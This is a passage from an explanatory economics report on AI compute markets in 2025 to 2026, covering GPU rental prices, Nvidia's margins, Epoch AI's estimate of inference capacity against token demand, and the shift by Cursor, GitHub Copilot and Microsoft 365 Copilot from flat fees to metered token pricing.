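At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, this owner would lose 9 cents an hour. At the March 2026 rent, it would make 56 cents an hour, or 25 cents if it had to borrow at 15 percent. So a fairly ordinary change in the market determines whether buying the chip was a good idea, and an owner with strong customers can profit at a rent where one with expensive loans would lose money.

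But once the owner has bought the chip, the $1.39 no longer affects the decision to rent it out, because the loan is due whether or not anyone uses the machine. Any rent above the 40 cents of running costs is better than leaving the chip idle, so rents could fall below full cost in 2025 without owners switching off their H100s.

A longer useful life lets a GPU's owner spread the loan over more years and collect rent after repaying it. Financial analysts had criticised rental companies for assuming that GPUs would last six years. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers in spring 2026 were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some of the renewals ran for four years.

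### How much of the cost is Nvidia's profit

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for its financial year ending in January 2025. This is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, but before expenses such as research and taxes. If the margin on an H100 matches the company's average and Nvidia receives the whole $30,000, its gross profit on each card is $22,500. Spread over the owner's loan in the same way, this is 78 cents per rented hour, or about 44 percent of the $1.79.

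Nvidia spends some of that on designing the next chip, and resellers take part of the listed price, so Nvidia's actual profit is smaller, though still large. If Nvidia's gross margin were 50 percent, the same card would sell for $15,000 and the owner's cost would fall by 52 cents an hour, to $1.27.

Customers might not get any of this saving. In a shortage, they would keep bidding rents up to the same level, and the owner would keep the 52 cents. Cheaper chips would lower rents only if owners bought more of them and TSMC and the memory makers could supply the parts. At least until production can grow, Nvidia's high margin therefore mostly affects how Nvidia and the chips' owners divide the money.

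Nvidia's 75 percent margin cannot explain why H100 rents rose in 2026 either, because one-year rents fell by about 30 percent in the year Nvidia earned that margin.

### Scarcity or market power

Most of the 65-cent rise between October and March looks like scarcity rent. Rental companies had been undercutting one another before the rise, and they did not merge or disappear over the winter. They also had no spare H100s to hold back, whereas a monopolist of the kind described earlier would have had idle machines. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Across the market, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026.

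Nearly all of the 65-cent rise was extra income for the chips' owners, except where an existing contract had fixed the rent. Higher costs don't explain the rise because most of these H100s were already installed, and expensive memory raises the price of a new server without changing the loan payments on an old one.

Market power further up the supply chain probably contributed to higher H100 rents. Some server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, which discouraged some rental companies from adding capacity. The server makers said they were protecting themselves against further increases in component prices. That may be true, but strong competition would have made it harder to charge customers for that protection. It is impossible to tell from the available data how much this added to the H100's rental price.

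Large AI developers also limited the supply by renewing their H100 contracts while they waited for newer chips, so few H100s returned to the market. Renewing made sense for any developer that feared being left without computing power, but it made the shortage worse for everyone else. Startups are now subletting their servers, which suggests that some of the demand was precautionary.

Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025) presents the main opposing view. It argues that the market for AI computing power is increasingly competitive and that regulating it may be premature. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, commissioned the study and chose its question, though the consultancy describes the findings as its own. The study found that there were more than 100 providers, that new ones were growing fast, and that the inflation-adjusted price of a unit of GPU processing speed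 had fallen about 74 percent since 2019.

The study was conducted between April and June 2025, near the end of a long decline in rents. It cites a fall in GPU rents from peaks of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. One-year H100 contracts had fallen much less, from roughly $3 to $2, so the larger drop probably compares the most expensive rentals of one year with the cheapest of the next. The 74 percent figure also doesn't measure the rent of a particular chip. If a new chip is three times as fast and costs twice as much to rent, each unit of speed costs a third less, even if the H100's rent has gone up.

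The later rise weakens the study's use of falling prices as evidence of competition, since prices fell and then rose with much the same sellers in the market, while the supply of chips relative to demand changed. The rise is still consistent with the claim that many rental companies compete, because competing sellers also charge more when they have too few chips.

The study counts 100 providers, but a given customer may have fewer options, because the study could not determine whether all 100 offer services that the customer could substitute for one another. It also cites an estimate that the three largest clouds might account for nearly 96 percent of new AI projects in public clouds. The study expected the shift from training towards inference to strengthen competition, because a wider range of providers can handle inference, but a few months later growing demand for inference was one of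 the main causes of the shortage.

### Who got chips when on-demand capacity sold out

Customers who already had chips did best. AI developers with four- or five-year contracts had secured whole clusters in advance and could add shorter rentals. Even on-demand customers kept their machines despite higher prices, because they might not have been able to rent them again.

Besides the going rate, neoclouds could ask new customers for longer contracts, larger advance payments and start dates that suited the provider. Some of the biggest stopped renting out single servers. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, a short summary posted by gmays.

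For a startup that wants 64 H100s, these terms can matter more than the hourly price. A one-year contract cost about $950,000 at October's rate, with $240,000 due in advance, and $1.3 million at March's rate, with $330,000 due in advance. A three-year minimum at March's rate means committing to nearly $4 million, which a young company may be unable to do even if the chips would be very useful to it.

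Spot buyers were served last, and were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's cloud, nearly three times the Ornn index in April. Some smaller customers sublet parts of clusters from other customers.

Hyperscalers gained influence over the supply as well as income from it. Lenders are reluctant to finance a neocloud's data centre unless a customer with excellent credit has promised to rent it. A hyperscaler often signs that contract and resells the capacity to an AI developer. SemiAnalysis warns that if lenders keep insisting on this arrangement, they will run out of projects to finance once the hyperscalers reach the limit of what they can guarantee. Until other lenders step in, a new neocloud may need the support of one of its largest competitors to build a data centre.

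Higher GPU rents have not yet raised prices for people who use AI models through an API. Phillips (2026) reported at the end of November, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices plunged. He attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that the industry is losing more and more money on what it sells.

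That conclusion doesn't follow from the two price trends alone. The chip cost of a token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. If the rent rises 38 percent but better software doubles the output, the chip cost per token falls 31 percent. Developers with older long-term contracts may not be paying the higher rents. A company that rents its own chips to train a model doesn't benefit from the price war and pays the new rent in full.

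## Whether the world's chips can meet demand for AI output: an estimate from May 2026

Rents reflect current demand for chips, but they don't measure how much AI output the chips could produce or how soon demand might exceed it. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla tried to estimate both in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). They calculated that Nvidia's newest chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each user sends, and that demand was probably growing much faster than this capacity. The essay is part of a more informal Epoch AI series that represents only its authors' views.

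### One AI model on 3.4 million chips

Emberson and Sevilla suppose that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 runs only Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. These Blackwell-generation chips, about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and was then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. Its design is public, whereas outsiders know little about how closed frontier models are built.

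The chips sit in racks of 72 that work as one machine. Each user sends one request and gets 1,000 tokens back. The tokens must arrive at 35 a second or faster, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable. A short request has 8,000 tokens of input. A medium one has 25,000, about the average for coding agents, and a long one has 128,000, which a long coding session can easily exceed.

### Calculation limits reading, and memory limits writing

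The model reads the whole input at once. Each token takes about 64 billion operations, two for each of the 32 billion parameters that Kimi uses at a time, plus those needed to compare the token with earlier ones. A GB200 rack can do at most 720 quadrillion operations a second, so it can read a short input in about one millisecond. The rack also has to move the model's parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors. This takes 0.87 milliseconds, but the rack does it only once for all the inputs it reads together. For short inputs from 100 users, the calculations take about 100 milliseconds and moving the parameters takes about one.

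Writing differs because the model produces one token at a time, and the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes again for each one. Moving the data for a 1,000-token answer therefore takes 868 milliseconds, while the calculation for one user takes about half a millisecond, so the processors spend most of the time waiting for memory.

Emberson and Sevilla assume that the total time is simply the larger of the two, calculation or memory. This is reasonable because the rack can do both at once, for example by fetching the next layer of the model while it calculates the current one. Providers also use the idle processors to read the next users' inputs while the memory is busy with the current answers. For *B* users with short requests, the times in milliseconds are:

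calculation time = 1.5 × *B*

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × *B*

The 0.5 in the second line comes from the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the model keeps for each user so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token.

### Why serving many users together saves money

The 869 milliseconds are the same for one user as for hundreds, so a provider can divide their cost among everyone it serves at once. Suppose each chip rents for $5 an hour, close to the three-year contracts described earlier. A rack then costs ten cents a second, and the two formulas give:

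| Users at once | Time to finish all answers | Output tokens per second | Rent per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | $87 |
| 10 | 0.87 seconds | 11,400 | $8.74 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | $0.92 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | $0.15 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | $0.15 |

Above 869 users, calculation becomes the limit, and adding more users only makes everyone wait longer. (Elsewhere in the essay the calculation for writing is 0.3 milliseconds per user instead of 0.5, which would move this point to about 1,090 users.)

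A laboratory that rents a rack to run Kimi for ten people at a time would pay almost sixty times as much per token as a busy provider. But adding users stops lowering the cost per token before a rack reaches a thousand simultaneous users, so a medium-sized provider can get the same saving as Google.

Providers can also spend less time waiting for memory by using a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, so moving the parameters once can yield several tokens. Emberson and Sevilla put the gain in total output at 1.6 to 2 times, but the gain disappears once calculation, rather than memory, limits output.

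### Why long inputs cost so much more

When the model processes an input, it compares each token with all the earlier ones. An input of 8,000 tokens requires about 32 million comparisons. An input of 128,000 tokens is 16 times as long but requires 256 times as many comparisons, about 8.2 billion.

Writing the answer also gets slower with longer requests, because the rack has to fetch the KV cache for every token. The cache is about 280 megabytes for a short request and about 4.5 gigabytes for a long one. Users share the model's parameters, but each has a separate cache. With about 110 long requests, the caches add up to as much data as the model itself, so adding users saves much less. Even for medium requests, adding users stops helping at about 130, compared with 869 for short ones.

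### From ideal machines to real ones

Real chips never reach their rated speeds. To correct for this, Emberson and Sevilla compared their formulas with 111 test runs from SemiAnalysis's collection of inference experiments. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The formulas fit best when they assumed 65 percent of the rated calculating speed, 30 percent of the rated memory speed and a delay of five milliseconds per token. For short requests, this lowered their estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 output tokens a second to 400,000. The largest test runs used much less than a full rack, so even the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

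For all 3.4 million chips, the results are as follows, with rent again at $5 per chip-hour:

| Request | Output tokens per second | Rent per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short (8,000 tokens of input) | 20 billion | $0.24 |
| Medium (25,000) | 6 billion | $0.79 |
| Long (128,000) | 500 million | $9.44 |

A request with 16 times as much input takes 40 times as much computing power to serve. If everyone shared the world's chips equally, each person could get about five long requests answered a day.

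The figure for long requests is probably too low for real coding agents, because Emberson and Sevilla treat every request as new. They leave out caching, which lets a provider skip most of the reading when an agent sends the same text again, though it does not speed up the writing.

Other simplifications make the estimate too high. Frontier models may be much more expensive to run than Kimi. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. If Moonshot sells roughly at cost and half of OpenAI's price is profit, as Emberson and Sevilla guess, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many tokens.

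Many of the chips were also not running yet. Epoch AI assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, which leaves about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them, so a frontier developer can run short of chips even when the world has plenty. The sales figures are also uncertain, and most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

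### How fast supply and demand grow

Emberson and Sevilla expect the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year, the same rate as the world's AI computing power. Total memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1 times a year, but the slower of the two limits supply in the long run. Memory speed may not keep growing faster, because AI chips already used over 90 percent of all high-bandwidth memory made in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and can hardly take a larger share.

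Nobody measures demand directly, so Emberson and Sevilla use three rough substitutes. One is Google's traffic across all its products, which had grown about tenfold in a year to 1.2 billion tokens a second. That figure very likely includes input. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, Google would be generating about 130 million output tokens a second, well within the estimated capacity. But much of this traffic probably consists of short search summaries, which don't need a trillion-parameter model. Google also decides which searches get a summary, so the figure partly reflects its product decisions.

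The research newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together serve about 5 billion tokens a second, and that this traffic is also growing about tenfold a year. This estimate covers more of the market, but here too nobody knows how many of the tokens came from large models. Both figures count only tokens that providers served, so they leave out any demand that went unmet because of rate limits. Price cuts also make use grow faster than it would have at a constant price.

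The remaining substitute is how much software engineers would use if everyone who uses AI daily used it as much as the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about one million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi. About 47 percent of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used AI daily in 2025. Together, these daily users would need about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate and 4 billion at Apple's.

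The lower figure seems plausible, since a million tokens a day from Kimi would cost about $12. The higher one is based on everyone reaching a spending limit. Over 250 working days a year, 14 million engineers spending $300 a day would cost their employers about $1 trillion. The higher figure is an estimate of how much engineers might use if someone else paid, not of demand at current prices.

### When a gap would open

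If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of 2.9 each year. The time until they meet is:

years = ln(capacity / demand) / ln(10 / 3.4)

| Requests and demand | Capacity divided by demand | Gap opens |
|---|---|---|
| Short, all providers' traffic | 36 | early 2029 |
| Medium, engineers at Meta's rate | 30 | early 2029 |
| Medium, engineers at Apple's limit | 1.5 | May 2026 |
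| Long, engineers at Meta's rate | 2.5 | November 2026 |
| Long, engineers at Apple's limit | 0.125 | before 2026 |

These dates count from the end of 2025 and assume that Exponential View's total includes eight input tokens per output token. If the typical model costs four times as much to serve as Kimi, every date comes about 15 months earlier. The essay's conclusion that a crunch is "likely near" therefore depends heavily on long requests and expensive models. For short questions to a model like Kimi, the chips of 2025 alone could keep up with tenfold yearly growth in demand until about mid-2027.

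### The argument from efficiency

The main reason to doubt the forecast is that it holds model size fixed. Users care about the quality of answers, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. By May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 had in August 2025.

Efficiency would not have to improve very fast to close the gap. If the chip time needed for the average token fell by a factor of 2.9 each year, tenfold growth in tokens would require only 3.4 times as much capacity. Something like this may already have been happening. Emberson and Sevilla suggest that smaller, more efficient models made the recent growth in traffic possible. They also point out that lower costs create new demand. An agent too expensive for routine work becomes worth running when its price falls, and better models give people more reasons to use them.

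### What happened by late 2026

Google's API traffic grew about 4.5-fold in a year, much less than tenfold. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives a figure of 7 billion tokens a minute, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives nearly 32 billion a year later. The comparison is imperfect because the tenfold growth was for all of Google's products, including search.

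Supply for AI agents grew faster than forecast, by the factor of 4.6 mentioned earlier, even though raw computing power grew more slowly, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI reports that new computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

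The gap would never widen if demand grew at the same rate as capacity for agents, but Google's traffic may have grown only as fast as its chips allowed. Its chief executive said in July that the company was still "supply constrained" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for chips as exceeding supply. The autumn's unsold servers are evidence against a shortage, at least for some owners. A shortage of the kind Emberson and Sevilla describe existed in 2026, but there is little evidence that it grew as quickly as their figures imply.

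### Expensive frontier models and smaller models for everyone else

Emberson and Sevilla predict that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. Developers would reserve the largest models for work such as coding, where better answers justify a high price per token.

Prices so far give the estimate mixed support. OpenAI's flagship cost $30 per million output tokens in spring 2026 and $40 in November, but the November model was also better. Google priced its new Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million tokens, as Rijo reported, far below the $8 that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for input alone.

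The prediction about everyday users has held up better. According to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, people without a paid plan have been able to use only Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three kinds of model in the Gemini app, since October 9. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) reported that subscribers to AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, are losing Pro, the strongest kind, while more expensive plans keep it. Argon is available in the app only on those more expensive plans.

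Emberson and Sevilla expect small models to improve fast enough that everyday users need not end up with less capable AI than before. That may be true over a year or two, but Google's free users lost their better models overnight. Google gave no reason, but it may have needed the chips for paying customers or wanted more people to subscribe.

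## Cursor and GitHub Copilot stop counting requests and start counting tokens

Google kept its monthly fees but removed stronger models from its cheaper plans. Two coding assistants, Cursor in June 2025 and GitHub Copilot in June 2026, also kept their fees but replaced the monthly allowance of requests with an amount of money to spend on tokens. Counting requests had worked when most were short questions, but not once a single request could keep an agent working for hours.

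### Why flat fees fail when use is expensive

Suppose an AI service with a flat fee has 100 subscribers. Ninety light users each cost the seller $5 a month in computing, and ten heavy users cost $150 each. The total is $1,950, so a fee of $20 just covers it. Each light user pays $15 more than their own use costs, and that money pays for most of the heavy users' computing.

The arrangement lasts only while the mix of customers stays the same, and a flat fee tends to change that mix by attracting people who expect to use the plan heavily, especially if a rival has just started charging by the token. If ten more heavy users join, costs rise to $3,450 but revenue rises only to $2,200. To break even, the seller would have to raise the fee to about $31. If half the light users then leave, the remaining 65 subscribers cost almost $50 each on average, and the fee has to rise again. Economists call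 this adverse selection, and it can also ruin an insurer that charges healthy and sick people the same premium.

A flat fee also gives users no reason to economise. A programmer will run a long agent task that uses $3 of computing even if they think it is worth only 50 cents, because it adds nothing to their bill. When chips are scarce, that task takes capacity from someone who may need it more.

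Telephone companies had a milder version of this problem, because an extra local call cost them very little and a person can only talk for so many hours a day. A programmer can run several agents day and night, so the heaviest users can cost hundreds of times as much as the lightest.

Buyers still like flat fees and will pay extra for them. Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *The Demand for Local Telephone Service*, found that households valued flat-rate service above metered service even when the bill would have been the same. Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, found that many customers of an internet provider had chosen a flat rate although paying by use would have cost them less. Some wanted protection from a surprisingly high bill, and some overestimated how much they would use. Others enjoyed the service less when they knew they were paying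 by use, as a passenger might in a metered taxi. Customers who overpaid on a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave the provider, so the overpayments increased its profits.

The preference can change, though. In *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, Miravete (2003) studied Kentucky households that could choose between flat and metered telephone service. They tended to leave the wrong plan even when switching saved them only a few dollars a month. They could learn from their bills because most people's calls don't change much from month to month, but the cost of an agent's work is much harder to learn from past bills.

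An AI company that drops its flat fee therefore gives up something customers would pay extra for. Dropping it makes sense only if heavy use now costs the company more than that extra payment can cover.

### Cursor replaces 500 requests with $20

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers can ask AI models to write and change software. It has some models of its own and buys access to others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Until June 2025, its $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month to outside models, and each request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. On June 16, Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of use at API prices. According to Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing*, $20 covered about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, 550 to Gemini or 650 to GPT-4.1, at median token use.

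For typical requests, this was a small change. A customer who used only Sonnet went from 250 requests to 225, and one who used Gemini or GPT-4.1 got slightly more than before. The change was much larger for people with difficult tasks, since the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. A median Sonnet 4 request cost about nine cents. A customer whose requests all cost ten times that could previously make 250 of them for $20, using $222 worth of tokens, but the new allowance covered 22.

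Willison guessed in *Cursor*, a blog post about the change, that the company had been losing money on experienced users who packed a lot of text into each request. He thought the period when investors paid for customers' tokens might be ending.

Cursor explained the new plan badly. It described the allowance as "rate limits", which suggests a cap that resets after a few hours, but the allowance was a sum of money for the whole month. It also advertised unlimited use, which applied only to code completion and to Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model according to available capacity. Customers who chose a frontier model themselves got $20 of usage a month, followed by a short grace period and then extra charges if they had allowed them.

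In replies to a forum post by Cursor (2025), one customer said they had believed the plan was unlimited, so they had sent the models large amounts of text and told them to try harder whenever the code didn't work. The same customer had never come close to the old limit of 500 requests. Another reported that four answers had used up $1.50 of the $2 spending limit they had set. A third customer said the software had shown a notice that they had saved $200 that month compared with API prices, ten times the price of the plan. Several objected that Cursor had changed the terms in the middle of a month they had already paid for.

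On July 4, Cursor apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges since June 16, but it kept the new prices. It said the vast majority of Pro users had not used up their included usage. This is consistent with the anger on the forum, because the new prices sharply raised costs for a small group of users, and satisfied customers have little reason to post.

### Buying from your competitors

One customer on the forum asked what advantage Cursor had now that it offered $20 of model use for $20. Anthropic sells a coding tool called Claude Code, and OpenAI sells Codex. Programmers can also use their own API accounts with free tools.

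Cursor would find it hard to match the subscriptions its suppliers can offer. Suppose a supplier spends 40 cents to produce tokens that it lists at $1. Its own $20 subscription can include $40 of use at list prices, which costs it $16 to provide, and still leave it $4. A company that buys the same tokens at list price and offers the same plan loses $20 on each customer who uses it fully. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Cursor said it sold use beyond its own plan's $20 at cost, so it made nothing on its heaviest customers' additional tokens.

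OpenAI and Anthropic may have offered generous subscriptions to compete with each other, so a margin squeeze doesn't prove that they were trying to drive out resellers. Cursor may have negotiated discounts, and it could buy from four developers, which limited the power of any one of them. But a choice of suppliers helps less if customers insist on a particular model. Several people on the forum cared mainly about Claude, and one complained that Auto would never select it.

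Cursor's new discount for heavy use also made it more expensive to switch between coding tools. Along with the change to Pro, Cursor introduced a $200 plan called Ultra, with 20 times as much use as Pro for ten times the price. Anthropic offered the same ratio for Claude Code. Willison expected that professional programmers could justify one such subscription but rarely two, and that those who had chosen one would be less likely to try the alternatives.

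SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December 2026, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026). Cursor can now presumably get xAI's models for what they cost to run. The acquisition leaves programmers with one fewer large seller of coding tools that isn't owned by a model developer.

### GitHub Copilot replaces requests with credits

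GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, sells the coding assistant Copilot. In 2025 it began limiting use of the best models by giving each customer an allowance of "premium requests", according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes*. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would replace premium requests with credits on June 1. It explained that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and that it had been paying much of the growing difference itself.

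One credit is worth one cent. GitHub deducts credits for input, cached input and output tokens at each model's listed API rates. Code completion, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, uses no credits. Subscribers who had paid for a year in advance could stay on request-based billing until their plan ran out, but GitHub raised the number of requests it charged for each use of a model.

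Plan prices stayed the same. Until June, customers who had used up their premium requests could keep working with a cheaper, less capable model. Now, customers who run out have only code completion until they upgrade, set a budget for additional credits, or reach the first day of the next month. This is probably the most important part of the change for someone who can't pay more.

Customers soon asked whether the allowances would be enough. GitHub responded in May with additional "flex" credits for individuals and a new plan called Max, as Binder (2026), in *GitHub Copilot individual plans*, announced. The prices and allowances were as follows:

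| Plan | Monthly price | Credits in the April announcement | Credits in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | – | $200 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19 ($30 from June to August) | $19 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39 ($70 from June to August) | $39 |

Individuals therefore still get a discount. Subscribers who spend every credit pay 50 cents per dollar of use on Max and 67 cents on Pro. But according to *Usage-based billing for individuals*, GitHub guarantees only the part of the allowance that matches the subscription price. The flex part is variable, so GitHub can reduce it when model prices or its own costs change. Credits left at the end of the month expire.

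Companies get no discount on credits. Since September, a $39 Enterprise subscription has included $31 less in credits than an individual Pro+ subscription at the same price. In return, companies can pool their credits, so light users still subsidize heavy ones, but only within the same company. In a team of ten on the Business plan, for example, if nine people each use $5, the tenth can use the remaining $145 of the $190 pool.

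The higher allowances for businesses were for existing customers and lasted only three months. When they ended, included use fell by 37 percent on Business and 44 percent on Enterprise, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). A company with 50 Enterprise users that spent its whole $3,500 pool every month in the summer would have had to buy $1,550 of additional credits in September to keep working at the same rate. Added to its $1,950 in subscriptions, this would have raised its monthly bill by almost 80 percent with no change in the price of the plan.

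### The pause in sign-ups

A week before the April announcement, GitHub tightened the limits on its individual plans and stopped letting companies buy Copilot Business through its website. It said these steps would protect reliability and performance. In *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*, Foley (2026) connected this emphasis on reliability to several disruptions earlier in the year, which officials had blamed partly on rising demand.

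GitHub had said that metering would reduce the need to restrict heavy users and that it would loosen the limits afterwards. But when metering started on June 1, new customers still couldn't sign up for Pro, Pro+, Max or the student plan. GitHub promised to reopen those sign-ups within weeks. At the end of August, GitHub (2026) was still preparing to reopen sign-ups for Business and Enterprise.

GitHub probably turned new customers away because it was short of computing power or expected to lose money on some of them. The discounted allowances make expected losses a possible explanation for individuals, but a less convincing one for companies, which were due to pay full price from September. Concerns about security or fraud may also have contributed. Even individuals willing to pay for additional credits can face a cap, which depends on their past use, their payment history and whether GitHub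 has verified their account.

In June, *Combien coûte l'IA*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, collected reactions from Copilot users. Some wrote that they had spent a month's credits in a day, and others in a few hours. These accounts are weak evidence of how many people ran out, but the way agents use tokens makes them easy to believe.

### What one agent session costs

An agent works in steps. In each step, the model reads the conversation so far and takes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step.

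Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000. The first step has 20,000 input tokens, the second 22,000 and the fiftieth 118,000. For *n* steps, the total is:

input tokens = 20,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

Fifty steps come to 3.45 million input tokens, although the conversation is only about 120,000 tokens long at the end. Suppose also that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added in each step, or 25,000 in total, and that the rest are file contents and test results. At the listed rates for Claude Fable 5.2, the session costs:

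| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 3.45 million at $8 = $27.60 | 118,000 at $10 = $1.18 |
| Cached input | – | 3.33 million at $0.20 = $0.67 |
| Output | 25,000 at $40 = $1.00 | 25,000 at $40 = $1.00 |
| **Total** | **$28.60** | **$2.85** |

(Prices are per million tokens. The $10 rate includes the surcharge for storing text in the five-minute cache.)

A $10 allowance would run out after 26 of the 50 steps without caching, but pays for three and a half sessions with it. The $15 that Pro subscribers get pays for five sessions, so a programmer who gives an agent five such tasks in one day could use up the month's credits without being careless. Under the old system, each of those sessions could have counted the same as a question that costs one cent.

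Doubling a session from 50 to 100 steps increases its input tokens almost three and a half times, to 11.9 million, and slightly more than doubles its cost with caching, to $6.52. A programmer can often save money by starting the next task in a new session instead of continuing a long one.

If the programmer stops for more than five minutes after step 40, the cache expires, and the provider has to process and store 98,000 tokens again. That adds 96 cents to the bill, a third of the price of the whole session.

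The choice of model affects the cost most. Claude Haiku 5.5's rates are an eightieth of Fable's, so the whole session would cost 36 cents on Haiku even without caching. But a weaker model may need more steps, or fail at a task that Fable would finish, so the saving per completed task is smaller than the difference in rates.

### Microsoft prepares to meter office work

Microsoft is now extending metering from programmers to office workers. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook and has little in common with GitHub Copilot apart from the name. The Business version is for companies with up to 300 users. Its monthly fee covers everyday work, but Microsoft charges separately for long tasks that agents carry out (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*).

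Customers used to have to set up an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, before they could run up metered charges. Microsoft told its resellers in its *September 2026 announcements* (2026) that new Copilot Business licences bought through them would have metering switched on from November 2. It then moved the date to December 1. *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026) reports that on November 4 the company postponed the change again, to between January and March 2027, citing feedback from resellers. In early December 2026, metering therefore still stayed off unless these customers switched it on.

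Once the change takes effect, each user will have a default limit of 4,000 credits a month, or about $40. The licence costs only $18 to $32 a month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). A company with 100 users could therefore pay up to $4,000 a month on top of $1,800 to $3,200 in licence fees without having chosen a limit. It would pay only for what its employees used, and its reseller could lower the limit to zero, but the reseller would have to do that separately for each customer or write software to do it.

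Companies previously had to opt in to paying for agents, but now they have to opt out, and many small companies will probably never change the default. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026) describes a related setting that automatically applies a customer's spending policy to services Microsoft adds later, unless an administrator turns it off. Microsoft's competitors, including Anthropic, also meter companies' use, but Microsoft already bills a very large number of offices.

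Microsoft meters Copilot to raise revenue as well as to cover its costs. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that metering increases the average revenue per user. Millward reported that the number of Copilot customers who used metered credits grew by more than 75 percent in one quarter.

Some customers might save money under metered pricing. Chris Miller, an executive at a Microsoft reseller, told CRN that as many as 80 percent of a company's users could be wasting their licences and that paying by use sometimes suits them better. But customers would have to drop the licence to get that saving, and Microsoft's new default adds metered charges to the licence fee instead of replacing it.

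### Fairer prices and less certain bills

Neither Cursor nor GitHub lowered its monthly fee when it introduced metering, so light users still pay as much as when they were subsidizing other people's agents. A Copilot Pro subscriber who uses $3 of credits still pays $10 and loses the rest. Heavy users lost most of their subsidy, and that money mainly went to the sellers or reduced their losses. Light users gain only if the change prevents a later fee increase, or if they cancel and buy tokens directly.

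Metered customers pay more than their use costs to run, because the API price includes the developer's profit. If a task costs $1.50 to run and $3 at list prices, a customer who thinks it is worth $2 won't run it, even though its value to them exceeds the cost of the computing. That is a waste when there are spare chips. In a shortage, the higher price can be useful, because someone with a more valuable task may be waiting for the same chips. Whether metering improves the use of AI therefore depends on how much of the price comes from scarcity and how much from market power.

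Heavy users with urgent work have the most to gain from metered pricing. Rate limits on a flat subscription stop important and trivial tasks alike, while a company on a metered plan can pay to finish the job. Customers on a purely flat plan don't have that option, and GitHub's continued restrictions show that metered customers don't always have it either.

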